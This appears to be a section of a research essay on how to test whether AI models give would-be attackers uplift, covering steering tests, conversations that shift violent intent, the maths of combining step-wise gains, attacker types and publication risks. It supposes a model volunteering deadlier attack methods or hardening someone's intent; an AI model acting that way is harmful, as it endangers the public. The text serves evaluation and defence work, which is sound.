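Comparing people with and without a model is less useful when the person does very little. A better test would give the same harmless project to an AI system, a novice with a chatbot and a novice with a search engine, then count the hours of human work and how often a person had to step in. For cyberattacks, researchers can run the whole test on an isolated network. For physical attacks, the test would leave out any step that must be done by hand, and it would be a weak test of suppliers' checks unless the suppliers treated the orders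 as real.

### From a weak method to a deadlier one

Changing someone's method could matter more than improving their skill, because methods differ so much in how many people they can kill. If a model persuaded someone to use a method that was just as likely to work but killed ten times as many people, expected deaths would rise tenfold. No laboratory trial has found a gain close to that size. But suggesting a method beyond the person's abilities could lower expected deaths, so a test has to score the method together with that person's chance of carrying it out.

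In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, one group used a model to improve an existing plan, which is close to a steering test. But everyone had to keep the same weapon and target. A steering test would let people change their method and give a comparison group the same extra time with a search engine.

The task could be harmless. Researchers might give people a small budget and a poor plan for raising money for charity, then see who switched to a better plan and how much each person raised. A second test, in a secure setting, would check whether the model suggests deadlier alternatives when a simulated user describes a weak attack. OpenAI runs its capability tests on versions of its models that almost never refuse, but tests of steering would also need to include the public version, because part of the danger is that a model might suggest an alternative nobody asked for.

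Neither test would show whether a real attacker would take the advice. Several of Simi's interviewees had ruled out killing from a distance because they considered it cowardly. People like them might ignore a deadlier suggestion, but someone who doesn't belong to a movement might follow it.

### Conversations that change intent

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and a conversation with one can strengthen the intent to attack even in people who would never have asked for technical help. It might also calm someone down, so a test has to be able to detect either effect.

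Researchers can't ethically try to make volunteers violent. They could recruit people who are angry about a real grievance and randomly assign them to talk it over with a model, to discuss something unrelated with the same model, or to do neither, then measure their anger and desire for revenge a few weeks later. They could also write conversations in which a fictional user moves towards violence, and ask crisis counsellors to rate replies from the model and from trained staff without being told who wrote each one.

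Attitudes predict violence so poorly that a change in what volunteers say may not lead to any change in attacks. A trial would also be far too small to detect an effect on one user in ten million. This is a good argument for OpenAI's preference for monitoring, since only the company that runs a chatbot sees enough conversations. If the company released an update to a random half of its users first, it could compare how often violent talk became more specific in each half. The comparison would still miss people who kept their plans to themselves.

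### Why step-by-step gains don't simply multiply

If an attack has five steps and a model makes each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, independently of the others, the gains multiply:

*1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 5.4*

An attacker with a 46 per cent chance of success at each of five steps has a 2 per cent chance of completing them all. Modest help at each step would raise that to about 11 per cent. On this reasoning, a model that looks only modestly helpful in every test could be very dangerous overall.

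In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success 1.32 times as likely for the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. That figure already covers completing all three tasks. Using it in such a calculation as the gain on each task would count the same help three times and make success appear 2.3 times as likely.

The estimate for one typical task was 1.42. Multiplied across three tasks, this gives 2.9, which is more than twice the estimate for the sequence and above the top of its plausible range, 2.35. The two needn't match exactly, because 1.42 is a prediction for a new task of the same kind, not an average of the three. But the raw results don't support a large combined gain either, since the share of people who completed the sequence was lower with models, at 0.79 times the share without them.

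Multiplying the uplift on each step can give the wrong overall uplift, because the true figure depends on which people the model helps. The table shows four invented cases, each with 100 people and two steps. In every case, the model raises the number of people who can do each step from 10 to 14, a 1.4-fold increase.

| Who can do what | Can do both steps without the model | Can do both steps with it |
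|---|---|---|
| The same 10 can do both; the model teaches one step to four people and the other step to four different people | 10 | 10 |
| The same 10 can do both; the model teaches both steps to the same four people | 10 | 14 |
| Skill at one step is unrelated to skill at the other | 1 | 2 |
| Ten can do only the first step and ten others only the second; the model teaches four in each group the step they lack | 0 | 8 |

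Testing each step separately would give the same result in all four cases, but the number of people who could complete both steps might not change, or might rise from zero to eight. Multiplying the two gains gives the right answer only in the third case.

The uncertainty multiplies too. The plausible range for a typical task runs from 0.74 to 2.62. If three tasks shared the same true effect, the combined range would be 0.4 to 18, and for five tasks it would be 0.2 to more than 120. Expert judgement does little to narrow the range. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of people would complete the sequence without models and 27 per cent with them. The actual figures were 6.6 per cent without models and 5.2 per cent with them.

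Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a whole sequence at once, where it is safe to do so. Hong and colleagues did this only in part. They supplied the materials, as well as the DNA for the virus task, so participants didn't have to use what they had made in the previous task. In a real project, a mistake in one step would carry over to the next.

Even a perfect laboratory trial would measure AI's effect on only one factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Expected harm also depends on how many people have intent, how many of them choose an effective method, and how many people each attack kills. Nobody has measured AI's effect on these factors. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance of success. Most uplift studies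 therefore measure the factor that experts disagree about least. If a model raised the share of would-be attackers with an effective method from 10 to 15 per cent, and the newcomers were as capable as the rest, that 1.5-fold increase would add more to expected harm than the 1.32-fold increase from the laboratory.

### Different attackers need different tests

| Attacker | What they have | What they lack | What to test first |
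|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a poor idea | Intent | A method they could carry out | Steering towards a deadlier method |
| Group with a technical obstacle | Intent, a method, money and time | The answer to a particular problem | Troubleshooting over many attempts |
| Trained insider | Skill and access | Intent, or knowledge of a neighbouring field | Expert work on unfamiliar problems |

The novices in most tests differ from those in the first row of the table. Gupta and colleagues deliberately left out people with no relevant training, except in the nuclear scenario, and OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds around people with a basic technical background. Someone who would otherwise attack with a knife may have no scientific training. Laboratory advice would probably be useless to them, but a suggestion suited to their abilities could be deadly.

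A group can keep trying, so a test that stops after one attempt will understate how much a model can help it. Boko Haram's fighters already had a target and a plan when a trench stopped them. Researchers should give teams several weeks, let them try again after failing, and record whether the model helps them solve a problem they couldn't solve without it.

Tests on novices could be badly misleading about the risk from trained insiders. NTI's *Risky Business* separates the risk that AI helps beginners from the risk that it makes experts more capable, and a model could make experts more capable without helping beginners much. One reason, Hong and colleagues suggest, is that an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

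A few experts could also matter more than many novices. If 1,000 willing novices each had a one-in-a-million chance of making a catastrophic weapon, a model that made them 1.4 times as likely to succeed would add 0.0004 expected attacks. If one willing expert had a one-in-100 chance, a model that doubled it would add 0.01, or 25 times as many. A fair test of how much a model helps experts would give trained scientists harmless work just outside their speciality and compare those who had a model with those who had only the internet and their usual journals. It would not measure how many of them might be willing to misuse their skills, which is a matter for employers and security services.

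The order of tests also depends on whether the aim is to prevent frequent small attacks or a rare catastrophe. If AI help with planning led to 20 more simple attacks a year that killed two people each, it would add 40 deaths a year. AI help with biological weapons would do the same expected harm if it raised the yearly chance of an attack that killed a million people by one in 25,000. No experiment could detect a change that small, so evaluators can't decide from measurements alone which kind of help matters more.

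A better reason to put catastrophic weapons first is that waiting to learn from mistakes with them is too dangerous. The first pandemic caused with a model's help might kill millions before anyone could react. If a chatbot helps people plan stabbings, police and the company may find the chat records and fix the model after the first few cases, though that is a terrible way to learn. Tests before release should therefore start with troubleshooting and expert work on the deadliest weapons. A steering test should come next, because it is cheap and nobody has run one. For simple attacks, developers can rely more on monitoring after release.

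### Testing ideas without spreading them

One objection to an experiment that asks people to think of attacks is that they might produce a good one. The experiment would also produce expert scores of how well each idea would work, which strengthens the objection, because attackers have responded more to evidence that a method works than to a bare list of methods. Anyone who read the scored list would have both the ideas and specialists' judgment of which would work best.

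Much of this danger is avoidable. The charity test produces no attack ideas. If researchers need to study violence directly, they could give participants a fixed list of widely reported methods, so that participants don't invent any. They would then record only whether talking to a model changes a participant's choice, and in which direction.

Some results would still be too dangerous to publish in full. Researchers could make public the study's design, the kind of attacker it represented, the size of the effect and what the developer did about it. They would restrict access to the ideas, conversations and individual scores, and store the ideas separately from the scores. Hong and colleagues had specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks of publication, even though their trial used a harmless virus. Amazon retrained its model before Gupta and colleagues published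 their results, so publication didn't expose an unfixed weakness.

Secrecy makes it harder for others to catch mistakes, and a company could use it to hide an embarrassing result. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with sensitive details removed and aims to have independent outsiders review them. For ideation tests, the reviewers would need to see the restricted material, or they could only check that the public summary was internally consistent. Even the size of an effect can be sensitive, because attackers who read that a certain model makes them ten times deadlier would know which one to use. The developer should therefore fix the model before anyone announces the number.

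### Whether models only repeat what is public

Another objection is that a model can't give attackers ideas because it only repeats what people have already published. OpenAI made a similar point after the Las Vegas explosion, when it said the information ChatGPT gave the attacker was already public.

Models have produced original mathematics, including proofs that nobody had published, so it has become much harder to argue that they can only repeat existing work.

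Success in mathematics doesn't show that a model can design attacks. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Nobody can check a plan for a physical attack that way, so the model would have to predict how people, materials and police would behave without testing its predictions.

An old idea can still be dangerous, though the objection also assumes that only new ones are. Terrorists rarely try anything new, and the idea of driving into a crowd was public for decades before such attacks spread. A model that could only repeat public knowledge could still introduce someone to a method they had never considered, or convince them that it would work. Tests of ideation were therefore worth running even when models produced no original ideas.

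Originality matters most for cyberattacks, where code works or fails within seconds, so a model can get feedback almost as quickly as in mathematics. That may be why OpenAI's threshold for devising new strategies applies to this field. OpenAI has since tested a newer model and concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".
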